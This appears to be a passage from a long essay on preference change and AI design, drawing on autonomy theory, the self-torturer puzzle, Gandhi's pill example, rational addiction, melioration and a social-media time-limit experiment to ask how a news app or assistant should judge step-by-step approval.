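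Franklin and colleagues call what people want about how their preferences form "preference-change preferences", and argue that a change can be wrong even if the person wanted the resulting preference. A smoker who wants to lose the craving might still object to someone removing it with hidden messages. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence undermines autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the preferences it gives them. Colburn's account rules out manipulation and induced addiction but permits learning and deliberate work on one's own character. It would also count against the news app if the reader thought she had simply discovered an interest in politics.

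In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) opens a longer argument about AI with the claim that human values are malleable. Ammann goes on to argue that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that this does not depend on which values result. For example, two people can both come to love jazz, one legitimately and the other not, so the difference cannot lie in whether loving jazz is good. Ammann proposes measuring legitimacy by how far people determine the change for themselves.

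*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, derives two requirements from a similar argument. AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values and should not prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement counts against any system that protects people by keeping their preferences fixed.

Self-determination is a plausible standard for judging the cases of the reader and her neighbour. The neighbour chose her job, could question the people she met, and knew why she had become interested in politics. The standard gives less guidance about Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. She was determining her own future, but she was also limiting what her later self could decide.

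### Education and therapy

Any limit on influence has to allow for teachers and therapists, because people go to them in order to change. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may likewise be the main benefit of an AI educational assistant or therapy chatbot.

They describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, initially wants and then trains to satisfy those wants over many conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. So a system can do harm by continuing to serve someone's initial preferences as well as by changing them.

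The proposals for removing influence fit tutoring and therapy badly. A short-sighted tutor would favour exercises that the pupil can get right today. If the penalty on preference shifts used random exercises as its baseline, a tutor would lose points for making a pupil love algebra. A path-specific objective does better if its designers treat the pupil's interests as delicate and her skills as open to influence. The tutor could then teach her fractions, but would get no credit for the extra practice she did because she had come to enjoy them. Even that division fails in therapy, which is often meant to change what a client wants, fears and cares about.

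Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. This baseline is better because it lets the system change the pupil a great deal, as long as a human tutor might have changed her in the same way. But human tutors vary, so someone has to decide which of them the system should imitate. Societies already make such decisions when schools teach tolerance or public health campaigns discourage smoking.

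The accounts of autonomy fit adult therapy fairly well. The client chooses to go, knows roughly what the therapy is for, can ask about the methods, and can leave. They fit the violin pupil less well if he is seven and fights every lesson. By Christman's 1991 test, his resistance counts against calling the love of music he eventually develops autonomous. In later work, Christman asks instead whether a person feels alienated from a trait when they reflect on how it developed. The grown violinist would probably pass that test, though the lessons helped form him.

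In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) sets out a dilemma about how adults can change their own values. If my new values follow from my old ones, I am only working out the implications of who I already was. If they don't, I change, but I have not changed myself. Callard answers that what I do now can depend on the values I am trying to acquire. A student who takes a music course to learn to appreciate music acts for the sake of a value she does not yet fully grasp. The news reader, by contrast, came to love feuds without trying to. Callard's answer doesn't help with the seven-year-old, since at first only his parents have the goal.

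*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, offers a way to govern influence without settling what each person truly prefers. It argues that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, and that the people a system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. An AI tutor would then have to do what we expect of a good tutor, which includes correcting mistakes the pupil would rather not hear about and making itself less necessary over time.

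Tutors and therapists can draw on professional traditions, but there is no agreement on what role a news feed should play. If the app is like a newspaper editor, it should keep showing council news even when few people click on it. If it is like an entertainer, it does its job by giving the reader more of what amuses her. She probably expected something closer to an editor when she opened it in January, and nobody told her when it stopped working like one.

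## Does approval of every step add up to approval of the whole?

In one version of the news reader's story, her preferences never change, yet she approves 52 weekly changes and rejects the result. Philosophers have studied a more extreme case of this kind since *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990). Quinn imagines a man who agrees to wear a medical device that runs an electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week the man can leave the dial alone or turn it up by one, and each turn earns him $10,000. He can never turn it back down. At the start of each week he can try out any settings he likes before the dial returns to its previous position, so he doesn't have to guess what higher settings feel like.

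He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but he can between settings that are far apart. At 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0. (The pain needn't be extreme at any one moment, as White (2015) notes in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, because it will last for the rest of his life.)

Let each number stand for stopping permanently at that setting with the money earned so far. With ≻ for "is better than", his preferences are:

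1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2, …, 1,000 ≻ 999, but 0 ≻ 1,000.

If he ranked the settings consistently, his first thousand preferences would lead him to prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0. Instead, he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a loop. He approves every step but rejects the whole, even though his preferences stay the same throughout, he knows all the facts and he has the willpower to stop.

Nearly everyone agrees that, roughly, he should turn the dial for a while, take the money and stop before the pain gets bad. It is harder to explain why he should stop at, say, 300 when he would rather be at 301.

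### Making a plan and keeping to it

Quinn answers that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. To find one, he can compare only settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list, but prefers some lower settings to 350, he plans to stop at 300. When he gets there he will want to go on, but he foresaw that when he made the plan, so Quinn thinks the plan still binds him. This departs from the usual theory of rational choice, under which people may abandon a plan whenever doing so would serve their preferences better.

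Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), doubt that breaking the plan must be a mistake. Suppose someone plans to stop at 25, decides when she gets there to go one step further, and stops at 26. She feels no different, has more money and is happy with the result. Michael Bratman had argued that people in her position should expect to regret abandoning the plan, because nothing would then stop them from going all the way to the top. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person knows the top setting is unacceptable and will stop somewhere before it, with or without a plan. Bratman's worry seems more realistic for ordinary people, who have some reason to doubt their next resolution when they have just broken one.

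White has a more basic objection. A man might make no plan, assuming he will stop before the pain gets too bad, but take the money every week and end up at 1,000. He has clearly gone wrong, but not by breaking a plan. His failure to make one doesn't explain what is so foolish about his conduct either, because a second man could also make no plan but stop in good time, and so avoid that foolishness. An account that depends on plans therefore cannot explain the difference between the two men.

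White proposes that the man should act as if he had made a sensible plan, whether or not he did. He may turn the dial only if that turn could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start. If no reasonable plan goes beyond 300, he should stop there. White thinks the man errs by judging each setting only against the one just before it, a "shifting baseline", when he should also compare it with where he began.

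The rule applies only to people who knew, or should have known, that a series of choices was coming, and it stops applying if something relevant changes in a way they couldn't have foreseen. White also accepts that the rule may offer no guidance to someone who has already passed every reasonable stopping point, because it is unclear whether a plan to reach 998 would have been more sensible than a plan to reach 999.

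### A bad sequence with no bad step

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the whole sequence can be irrational even if no single turn of the dial is. They compare the self-torturer's aim of living a fairly pain-free life with writing a book. A book takes many hours of work, but the writer could have skipped any one of those hours and still finished. But if she takes a break every time she would prefer one, she will never finish. They call such aims "vague projects". A vague project requires people to do enough work on it over time, and it permits them to work on it even at moments when something else looks better. The self-torturer must therefore stop somewhere, and he may refuse the money at a point where refusing would look foolish if he faced only that one choice.

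They support this view with two variations on the case. In one, a man with mild back pain can earn $100,000 by accepting a single injection that makes the pain imperceptibly worse. He should surely take the money, although a long series of injections would be a disaster. In the other, a self-torturer forgets each turn of the dial, believes that an old injury is causing his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. He ends up in agony without seeming irrational at any point.

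The news reader is more like this forgetful man than like the one in Quinn's puzzle. Her memory is fine, but she didn't know that more changes in the same direction were coming. White's rule doesn't apply to her unless she should have expected them. The app's designers had a record of every change, so they were in a much better position to notice the problem.

White objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman's theory doesn't settle when people may put a vague project first. Suppose a nearby power plant leaks enough radiation to shorten your life considerably if you stay in your office. Writing an article is a vague project, and typing is the kind of thing it requires, but it would be absurd to stay and type when you could finish the article at home. The theory therefore needs a restriction, and an obvious one is that people shouldn't give up a large gain when doing so makes no appreciable difference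 to any of their projects. But that restriction would require the self-torturer to keep turning the dial. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain well what is wrong with ending up at 1,000, but they give him little help in deciding whether to turn the dial this week.

The same structure can stop people from reaching results they want. In an example from the philosopher Richard Tuck, a shepherd wants to build a heap of stones to guide him in the hills. One stone never seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap, so he always has a reason to rest a little longer, and by nightfall he has built nothing. An app that offered the violin pupil the evening off every day could get a grateful yes each time and leave the pupil unable to play. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) applies the puzzle to governments. A slightly higher aviation tax in one country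 puts some people out of work and makes a negligible difference to the climate, so a government that judged each such policy alone could reject them all.

Chrisoula Andreou argues in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2020) that philosophers usually describe the problem misleadingly, as a series of rational choices that leads the man to an option he likes less than the one he started with. When preferences form a loop, every option is worse than some other (0 is worse than 1, 26 than 27, and 1,000 than 0), so being worse than another option can't be what makes the top setting a disaster. Andreou points out that people also sort options into categories, such as terrible, acceptable and good. The man ends up with something terrible when he could have had something good, and on her account rationality includes avoiding that.

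A system could use this idea by asking the news reader to rate her current mix from terrible to excellent, without mentioning last week's. If her standards stay the same, her ratings will fall over the year even though she calls each change an improvement. But people's standards often shift as they get used to things, so she may not mean the same thing by "good" in December as she did in January.

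### Whether the loop is a mistake

Unlike the philosophers discussed so far, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, do not accept that the man's looped preferences are reasonable. They argue first that the description of the case contradicts itself. If the man feels no pain at 0, and every setting feels exactly like the one before, he must feel no pain at 1,000. So some neighbouring settings must feel different, if only in how often he would describe the pain as slight. For example, he might feel slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% of the time at setting 11, and nothing the rest of the time. He then has to decide whether $10,000 is worth that extra discomfort for the rest of his life.

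He might still get into a loop if he treats each increase in pain as too small to matter. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace this to a common shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people often ignore the first respect and decide on the second. The man sees nearly the same pain and noticeably more money, so he chooses the money a thousand times without weighing the pain. The psychologist Amos Tversky exploited this shortcut in experiments to get people to make looped choices. When he told them what they had done, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

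Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest comparing every setting with the same baseline. The man could ask how much money would make staying at 0 as attractive as moving to a given setting. Suppose he would need $60,000 to forgo setting 11, but would pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749. Once he has given every setting a dollar value in this way, his preferences can't form a loop. He should consider the settings out of order, so that he doesn't go back to comparing adjacent ones.

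Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the puzzle doesn't depend on imperceptible pain. Suppose someone drives slightly over the speed limit to avoid being late for a meeting. The extra risk is about the same each time, so there is no particular trip on which speeding stops being worth it. A theory that requires consistent preferences seems to imply that the driver should either always speed in such cases or never speed. Many people think it is fine to speed occasionally but reckless to do it for a lifetime. Defenders of consistency could answer that if a risk isn't worth taking a thousand times, it probably isn't worth taking once, but by that reasoning, sensible people shouldn't do many of the things they do.

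Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), thinks the puzzle comes from vagueness. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet five grains are not a heap. Similarly, no single turn of the dial seems to be the first that isn't worth it, but there may still be such a turn. In Elson's illustrative model, each turn brings money worth 5 units and increases the total pain by about a third. The tenth turn adds about 4.3 units of pain and the eleventh about 5.8, so the man should stop at 10. Real preferences are less exact, so the best stopping point becomes a range within which he should stop.

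The 2016 blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* similarly argues that the wish to avoid pain is graded, not vague, because less pain is always better and no particular level counts as enough. Tenenbaum still resists the idea that there must be a last safe moment to stop. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, he applies this to someone who must stop listening to the radio in time to bake. Elson concedes that truly imperceptible increases in pain would cause trouble for every theory, including his own.

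Designers don't have to settle whether some single step was a mistake. The man can see that something is wrong by comparing settings that are far apart, because his preferences are the same at every setting.

### When each step changes the person

That remedy can fail when the steps change what someone wants. In an example from Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

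Suppose each pill removes one percentage point of Gandhi's reluctance to kill. At first he is willing to take five pills but no more, because he is sure he will keep his ideals with 95% of his reluctance. By the time he is offered a sixth, he cares slightly less about pacifism. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable losing another 5 points, he will go from 95% to 90%, then to 85%, and eventually he will be willing to kill anyone.

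Gandhi's case, unlike the self-torturer's, doesn't require looped preferences or overlooking a small loss. Each version of Gandhi can rank all the possible outcomes consistently, but the versions rank them differently. Comparing distant states would alarm the original Gandhi but might not trouble the man at 50%, who may think his former self was self-righteous. The pills form what von Weizsäcker calls an improvement sequence, since each Gandhi prefers the next step, but the original Gandhi would much rather stay as he is than complete the sequence.

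Gandhi therefore has to set a limit before he takes the first pill. He will choose 95% if he sets it now, 94% if he takes one pill first, and 90% if he takes five. Each pill he takes to find out what the pills are like lowers the limit he will choose, even though trying them first may seem prudent.

He also has to protect the limit, because the man at 95% will want to break it. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The second arrangement works only if the later Gandhi cares more about those possessions than about another $1 million. The friend's values also have to stay the same, so he shouldn't be taking the pills too.

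White's rule seems to forbid the sixth pill, because Gandhi could foresee how his preferences would change. But it is hard to see why Gandhi, once at 95%, would follow it. The self-torturer is reminded that he still wants to avoid agony when he imagines the plan he should have made, whereas Gandhi would only learn what a former self wanted.

If Gandhi can't protect the limit, he may have to refuse even the first pill. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore contrasts judging a first step by the best sequence a person could follow afterwards with judging it by what the person would actually do afterwards. Portmore favours a modified version of the first approach, which counts only what people could do while responding properly to their reasons. That suits a self-torturer who can rely on himself to stop. Without protection, Gandhi knows that his later selves will take more pills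 for their own reasons, so he has to consider where the first pill will lead.

### What a system would need to ask

Suppose three readers each answer "better" to all 52 of the app's Sunday questions. One has found news that suits her better, one has suffered small losses without noticing, and one has changed her tastes. All three answered honestly, and their answers are identical, so no analysis of those answers can tell the readers apart.

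Pattern questions can identify the reader with the small losses, but the app has to choose which weeks to ask her about. Counting the starting mix, a year contains 53 mixes and 1,378 pairs, far too many to ask about. Using only every tenth week leaves six mixes and 15 pairs. The gap between the chosen weeks has to be wide enough for her to notice the differences, but narrow enough that she doesn't lose much between one comparison and the next.

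Comparing each mix only with January's would take even fewer questions, but it might reveal the problem too late. In Elson's model of the self-torturer, setting 10 is worth about 32 units overall and setting 15 only about 2, which is still slightly better than setting 0. Someone who stopped only when he began to prefer the starting point would go well past the best setting. The app should therefore also ask the reader to compare her current mix with the best earlier one.

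Neither kind of comparison helps the reader once her tastes have changed, so the app has to consult her in January. A forecast of where the weekly changes are heading could be wrong. Setting a limit, such as three stories about feuds a day, takes less foresight, because she can decide what to rule out without knowing how the app might change her tastes.

A limit does little to protect the reader if she can remove it with one tap in the middle of a story, just as Gandhi's oath would do little if he could cancel it while holding the sixth pill. The app could delay any change to the limit by a month, or require the agreement of a friend she named in January. Its designers should also keep the software trained on her clicks from learning to steer her into removing the limit.

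### When a limit blocks a good change

Some of the mistakes that limits cause are minor. If the reader's limit is three feuds a day and four would have been just as good, she loses very little. The woman who planned to stop at setting 25 would also lose very little by keeping to her plan. The mistakes matter more when circumstances change. If the reader decides in June to run for the city council, she may need to follow every local feud, and a limit from January would prevent that. White's exception for unforeseen changes would let her lift the limit.

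The hardest cases are those in which the change in preferences is an improvement. Suppose a hired killer receives $1 million for each pill he takes that makes him 1% more reluctant to kill. He doesn't mind becoming slightly gentler but would hate to become a pacifist, so he takes five pills and has a friend stop him from taking more. His situation has the same structure as Gandhi's, and his limit works equally well, but it keeps him a killer. On a smaller scale, a reader who finds court reporting dull in January might limit it to one story a week and never learn to love it.

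A month's delay would let this reader change her mind, because the app would give her more court reporting if she still wanted it afterwards. But the delay wouldn't stop Gandhi at 95%, who would still want the sixth pill when the month was over. A limit strong enough to stop him would also stop the reader who had good reason to change. Whether it is worse to allow a bad change or to block a good one depends largely on whether people can undo the result. The reader can usually return to her old news mix, so a delay and an easy way to switch back are probably enough for her, whereas Gandhi has good reason to want a limit he can't remove.

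## Are regretted habits chosen or fallen into?

A woman who has smoked twenty cigarettes a day for twenty years has lit about 146,000 of them. If she says she wishes she had never started, her words conflict with her choices. Addiction researchers disagree about how to interpret such choices. Smoking may suit her better than the alternatives, or she may have made the same mistake thousands of times. The same question arises about someone who spends two hours on a phone every evening and says it is too much.

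### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions usually result from forward-looking choice with stable preferences. In their model, a person's enjoyment depends on how much of an addictive good she consumes now, c, and on a stock, S, that past use builds up and time wears away. In a version with separate periods,

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + cₜ,

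where δ is the share of the stock that fades each period. For a harmful good such as cigarettes, a larger stock makes the smoker worse off overall, through poorer health or lower earnings, but it also makes the next cigarette more appealing. She knows both facts. To the price in the shop she adds the harm that today's cigarette will do later, and she smokes only if the cigarette is worth this full price. Becker and Murphy call her potentially addicted if smoking more today leads her to smoke more in future.

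Their definition also covers good habits, such as jogging or religion, in which past use makes life better. An adult who practises the violin through several dull years could be building up a stock of such past use.

In the theory, when the pull of past use is strong enough, there is a critical level of S below which use falls to nothing and above which it climbs to a high level. This could be why few people smoke a little, and why a temporary shock such as a divorce or a war can leave someone with a permanent habit. The theory also explains why people often end strong addictions abruptly. They accept a large loss in the short term for an even larger gain later, which takes foresight. As evidence of foresight, Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that news about the health risks had cut American cigarette consumption per person by 34% eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report.

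Becker and Murphy's theory leaves little room for regret, because it holds that a smoker approved the whole course of her habit, as she foresaw it, before she started. She may be sorry about the bereavement that led her to smoke, and Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, but they think she would be unhappier if someone stopped her smoking. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't, and argue that both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs.

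Becker and Murphy use "rational" in a weak sense. Their definition allows any degree of impatience, so it covers even a person who ignores the future entirely, though they ask whether such a person deserves the label. Even a perfectly consistent plan may be a bad one. Still, the theory makes a testable prediction. A forward-looking person who learns that an addictive good will cost more next month should cut down now, because a smaller habit will make the higher price easier to manage.

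### Choosing whatever pays best now

In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) explain habits such as exercising too little or working too late as the result of many small choices rather than a single decision. They observe that people's complaints about their own conduct tend to concern habits of this kind. They call the tendency to pick whichever option is most rewarding now, while neglecting how the choice will change later rewards, "melioration". This tendency predictably leaves people worse off by their own preferences.

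Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between options A and B. Let x be the share of her last ten choices that went to A. Then:

A pays 5 − 4x

B pays 4 − 4x.

A always pays 1 more than B. But someone who always chooses A has x = 1 and earns 1 per choice, while someone who always chooses B has x = 0 and earns 4. For a steady mix of the two, the average payment is

x(5 − 4x) + (1 − x)(4 − 4x) = 4 − 3x,

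so she earns less the more often she chooses A.

If she has been choosing B and switches to A, her first payment is 5, the next is 4.6, and from the eleventh choice onwards she gets 1. At every point B would have paid even less. She overlooks that each choice of A pays her 1 extra at once but takes 0.4 from each of her next ten payments, for a net loss of 3.

Going back to B pays less at first. Her first B choice pays nothing, her second 0.4 and her third 0.8, while A would have paid 1 each time. Her total doesn't catch up with what she would have earned by staying with A until the sixth choice, so if she judged B by its first few payments, she would give up.

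Unlike the self-torturer's preferences, hers contain no loop, because she simply wants more money. She could show with a little arithmetic that each choice of A is a mistake, but she approves each one because she compares only the two payments in front of her.

### What people did in the experiments

In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) tested whether people choose this way. Volunteers at Harvard and the University of Chicago operated a "money machine" on a computer screen by repeatedly choosing between two coin hoppers, and typically earned about $10 for a session of an hour or less. They had a practice period, but in most of the experiments the researchers didn't tell them how their choices affected later payments.

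In the version closest to the example, coins from one hopper always fell two seconds faster, but each choice of that hopper slowed both hoppers for the next ten choices. Participants had a fixed 15 minutes to collect coins, so always taking the faster coin earned them the least. In another version, the tempting coins were worth more instead of arriving sooner. The table shows how often people chose the tempting option in the later part of a session:

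| Setting | Choices that went to the tempting option |
| --- | --- |
| Tempting coins worth more, last ten choices counted | 31% |
| Tempting coins faster, last ten choices counted | 78% |
| Tempting coins faster, last three choices counted | 46% |
| Tempting payments faster, no hint | 86% |
| Tempting payments faster, hint that choices might affect later speeds | 73% |
| Tempting payments faster, hint saying which option slowed both | 40% |

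People did much better when they could read the payoffs as numbers and when the effects of a choice wore off quickly. Both results suggest they often failed to notice the delayed cost. Impatience may have played a small part. When each coin counted as a loss, so that impatience would have helped, people chose slightly better, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The results with hints are the most interesting, although each group had only 12 people. Even among those told which option slowed the payments, only three came close to the best strategy. Some people who chose badly could state a sensible rule afterwards. Others said they hadn't believed the hint, or had come to doubt it because of their results. With no hint, the people who did worst often gave the clearest account of their method, which was to take the shorter wait each time. They would presumably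 have sincerely approved each choice if asked.

Later studies suggest that people can learn to avoid the trap. *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities* (Stillwell and Tunney, 2012) reviews this work, including one experiment in which hints didn't help and another in which people chose well after about 1,000 trials with regular feedback on how they compared with the best possible result. Stillwell and Tunney's own game separated the two effects of a choice. One button gave 10 points and the other 5, but using the 10-point button made the session end sooner. Always choosing it earned 530 points, against 750 for always choosing the other. The 49 participants chose the better button increasingly often over eight sessions, whether or not their pay depended on their score. They could do well without understanding the whole formula, as long as they knew that one button made later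 turns use up more of the session and the other made them use up less.

So melioration looks more like a failure to learn than a fixed feature of human choice. That is only partly reassuring, because a smoker doesn't get a score after each cigarette comparing her with someone who never smoked. The losses in the laboratory also came within minutes and in the same units as the gains, which is rarely true elsewhere.

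### One drink at a time

The psychologist Gene Heyman used these ideas to explain addiction. His book *Addiction* (2013) describes a dinner guest whose host keeps offering brandy. Each time, the guest would rather have the drink than not. But every brandy makes later brandies less enjoyable and damages the rest of his life, and his family will disown him if he comes home drunk again. He accepts every offer if he considers one drink at a time, but none if he considers the evening and its consequences as a whole. Heyman calls these the local and global ways of framing a choice, and they correspond closely to judging steps and judging a trajectory.

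Heyman's account explains how someone can use a drug more while enjoying it less. People choose according to relative value, so if drinking reduces a man's enjoyment of work and family life faster than it reduces his enjoyment of drinking, drinking becomes more attractive by comparison. A record of rising consumption might then reflect how little he has left to enjoy. *Resolving the contradictions of addiction* (Heyman, 1996) explains relapse as a shift from the global frame back to the local one.

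Heyman also rejects the view that addiction is a brain disease that removes the ability to refuse. Surveys in the United States show that most people who become addicted to illegal drugs no longer meet the criteria by about age 30, mostly without treatment. They often cite money, fear of prison or family responsibilities as their reasons for stopping. If drugs steadily destroyed the capacity to stop, the chance of recovery should fall with years of use, but in a large national survey the yearly chance stayed about the same however long people had been dependent. On Heyman's fitted curves, half of those who eventually recover do so within about 4 years for cocaine and 14 for alcohol.

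This is good evidence that many addicts can quit, though a survey relies on people's memories and leaves out those who died. It is much weaker evidence that those who don't quit want to continue.

In *Control versus causation of addiction*, a reply to Heyman's earlier paper, Berridge and Robinson (1996) doubted that features of drugs such as immediate reward and clouded judgement could explain relapse. They suggested that an explanation may require lasting changes in the brain systems that make drugs attractive, though they thought Heyman's model useful for finding ways to control drug use. In related work, they distinguish "wanting" from "liking", so a person can crave a drug more without enjoying it more. If they are right, repeated use shows what someone craves, which may differ from what she likes or thinks best.

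Heyman (2013) answers the disease view by pointing out that every change in preference must involve a change in the brain. Heyman also describes an experiment in which rats that had taken large amounts of cocaine for weeks still usually chose saccharin when they could have either. This doesn't fully answer Berridge and Robinson's point. If someone who has stayed sober for a year by considering her life as a whole goes back to thinking one drink at a time, something must explain the change, and a lasting sensitivity to the drug could explain it.

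### Successive selves and triggered mistakes

Melioration doesn't require a divided person, only one who overlooks something. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks that people can foresee a bad choice, oppose it in advance and still make it. Ainslie (2013) traces this to the way people and other animals discount delayed rewards. In a simple version, a reward of size A after a delay of D days has the present value

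V = A / (1 + D).

Suppose a man discounts a reward by dividing its value by one plus the delay in days. On Sunday night he can watch videos until two in the morning, which is worth 6 to him at once, or sleep and have a good Monday, worth 10 a day later. On Wednesday, four days ahead, the videos are worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the good Monday 10/6, or about 1.7, so he plans to sleep. On Sunday night the videos are worth 6 and the good Monday only 5, so he watches them. His preference for the videos is temporary, and by Monday he wishes he had slept. In Becker and Murphy's model, by contrast, people discount the future at a constant rate, so their ranking never reverses just because a reward is getting closer.

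Ainslie treats such conflicts as a kind of bargaining between successive selves. Tonight's self cannot control next week's, but he may take his behaviour tonight as a sign of what he will do on later Sundays. If he expects that giving in tonight means giving in on the next six Sundays too, he is choosing between seven good Mondays and seven nights of videos. By the same formula, the Mondays are now worth about 8.0 and the videos about 7.9, so he goes to bed. This arrangement is fragile because it depends on his believing that tonight sets a precedent. If he can plausibly treat tonight as an exception, such as a holiday, he is again comparing one night of videos, worth 6, with one good Monday, worth 5.

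Ainslie also doesn't think that addiction requires a substance. He sees no sharp line between addictions, bad habits and "positive addictions" such as playing an instrument. People can become absorbed in solitaire, where the only thing at stake is the interest they have put into it. On this view, it would not be strange for a phone to become as hard to give up as alcohol.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe a different kind of division in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). They argue that much drug use by addicts is a mistake. A cue, such as the smell of smoke in a bar, can put someone into a "hot" state in which she uses the drug whatever her underlying preferences. Past use makes her more sensitive to these cues. In her "cold" state she deliberates properly and knows the danger, so she may avoid the bar or enter a clinic. A two-system model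 of browsing applies a similar idea to feeds.

Suppose she really wants to smoke on two evenings out of ten, and cues trigger smoking on half of the other eight. She will smoke on six evenings, and an observer who infers her preferences from her behaviour will overestimate how often she wants to smoke by a factor of three. Biological evidence gives some support to this cue-based account but does not refute Becker and Murphy's. Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, reviewed research on opiates and found support for the assumption that past use makes present use more appealing, as well as evidence that cues, attention and self-control are important.

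### An experiment with phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested several of these ideas on social media. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads. An app recorded participants' time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which initially averaged 153 minutes a day.

Allcott and colleagues offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks, and told them about the offer three weeks in advance. While the payments lasted, these people used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This is what we would expect if past use makes present use more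 appealing, and it suggests that social media use is habit-forming.

Participants' behavior in the weeks before the payments fits Becker and Murphy's theory less well. If they had looked ahead, they would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. They reduced their use by only about 5 minutes a day, roughly 12% of what the researchers' model predicted for people who fully attended to their habits. Most of that reduction came soon after the announcement, whereas a forward-looking person would have cut down most just before the payments began. Yet participants predicted quite accurately that the incentive would have lasting effects. They knew about the habit but acted almost as if they didn't, like the people at the money machine who could state the right rule but didn't follow it. Allcott and colleagues point out that this result is compatible with earlier studies that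 rejected complete short-sightedness, since people can give the future some weight but far too little.

Separately, the researchers gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately. The tool was optional, but it reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and 78% of the group still had limits tight enough to matter in the final weeks. About half of the saved time went to other apps on the phone. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

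To estimate how much use comes from poor self-control, Allcott and colleagues added temptation to a model like Becker and Murphy's. When planning ahead, a person values an amount of use x at u(x, S). When the time comes, she chooses as if it were worth

u(x, S) + γx,

where γ measures temptation. They estimated that removing temptation would reduce use of the six apps by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than double the direct effect of the limits because of habit. Less use today makes the apps less appealing tomorrow, and the reductions build on one another.

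The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and they followed survey guidance to set limits that matched their stated ideals. An unexplained button in a settings menu would therefore probably have a smaller effect. The average also hides large differences among participants, 42% of whom said at the start that they used their phones the right amount.

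In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to the experiment after the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, which found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The experiment supports the claim that many people have trouble controlling their use. But it didn't compare designs, so it can't show how much of the trouble comes from features such as endless scrolling and how much from the appeal of seeing what friends are doing.

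### What a wish for limits can show

Someone who sets a time limit on Monday expects to want another half hour on Tuesday night and doesn't want to act on that wish. Her limit is direct evidence of a gap between approving each step and approving the whole, because she expects to accept each extra half hour when it comes but rejects the pattern they add up to. Becker and Murphy's consistent planner would have no reason to set such a limit, since it could only rule out what she would have chosen for good reasons. The demand for limits favours Ainslie's theory, or Bernheim and Rangel's, in which people foresee choices they oppose.

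It isn't evidence against melioration, which could occur alongside such conflicts. But pure meliorators would not ask for limits, because they haven't noticed the harm. Someone's lack of interest in limits is therefore poor evidence that her habits suit her.

A wish for limits also doesn't prove that the person who sets them is right. In the phone experiment, γ is by definition the difference between what people choose in the moment and what they would have chosen in advance. Calling this difference a self-control problem assumes that the advance judgement should take precedence. But people can easily undervalue a pleasure that is still a day away. Regret has a similar weakness, since a drinker who condemns last night's party the next morning is judging it when the enjoyment is over and he has a headache.

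People may also set limits because they think they ought to use their phones less, although keeping the limits for 12 weeks suggests that many did want to. Some limits are clearly bad for the people who set them, such as when someone with an eating disorder locks the kitchen at night or a workaholic blocks calls from friends.

The case for the reflective judgement is much stronger when the habit also leaves people worse off by the standards they use in the moment. In the example with A and B, the momentary self and the reflective self count the same money, and the habit pays 1 when its alternative would pay 4, so nobody has to decide which self to trust. Heyman's drinker is in a similar position if his tenth brandy gives him less pleasure than a sober evening once did.

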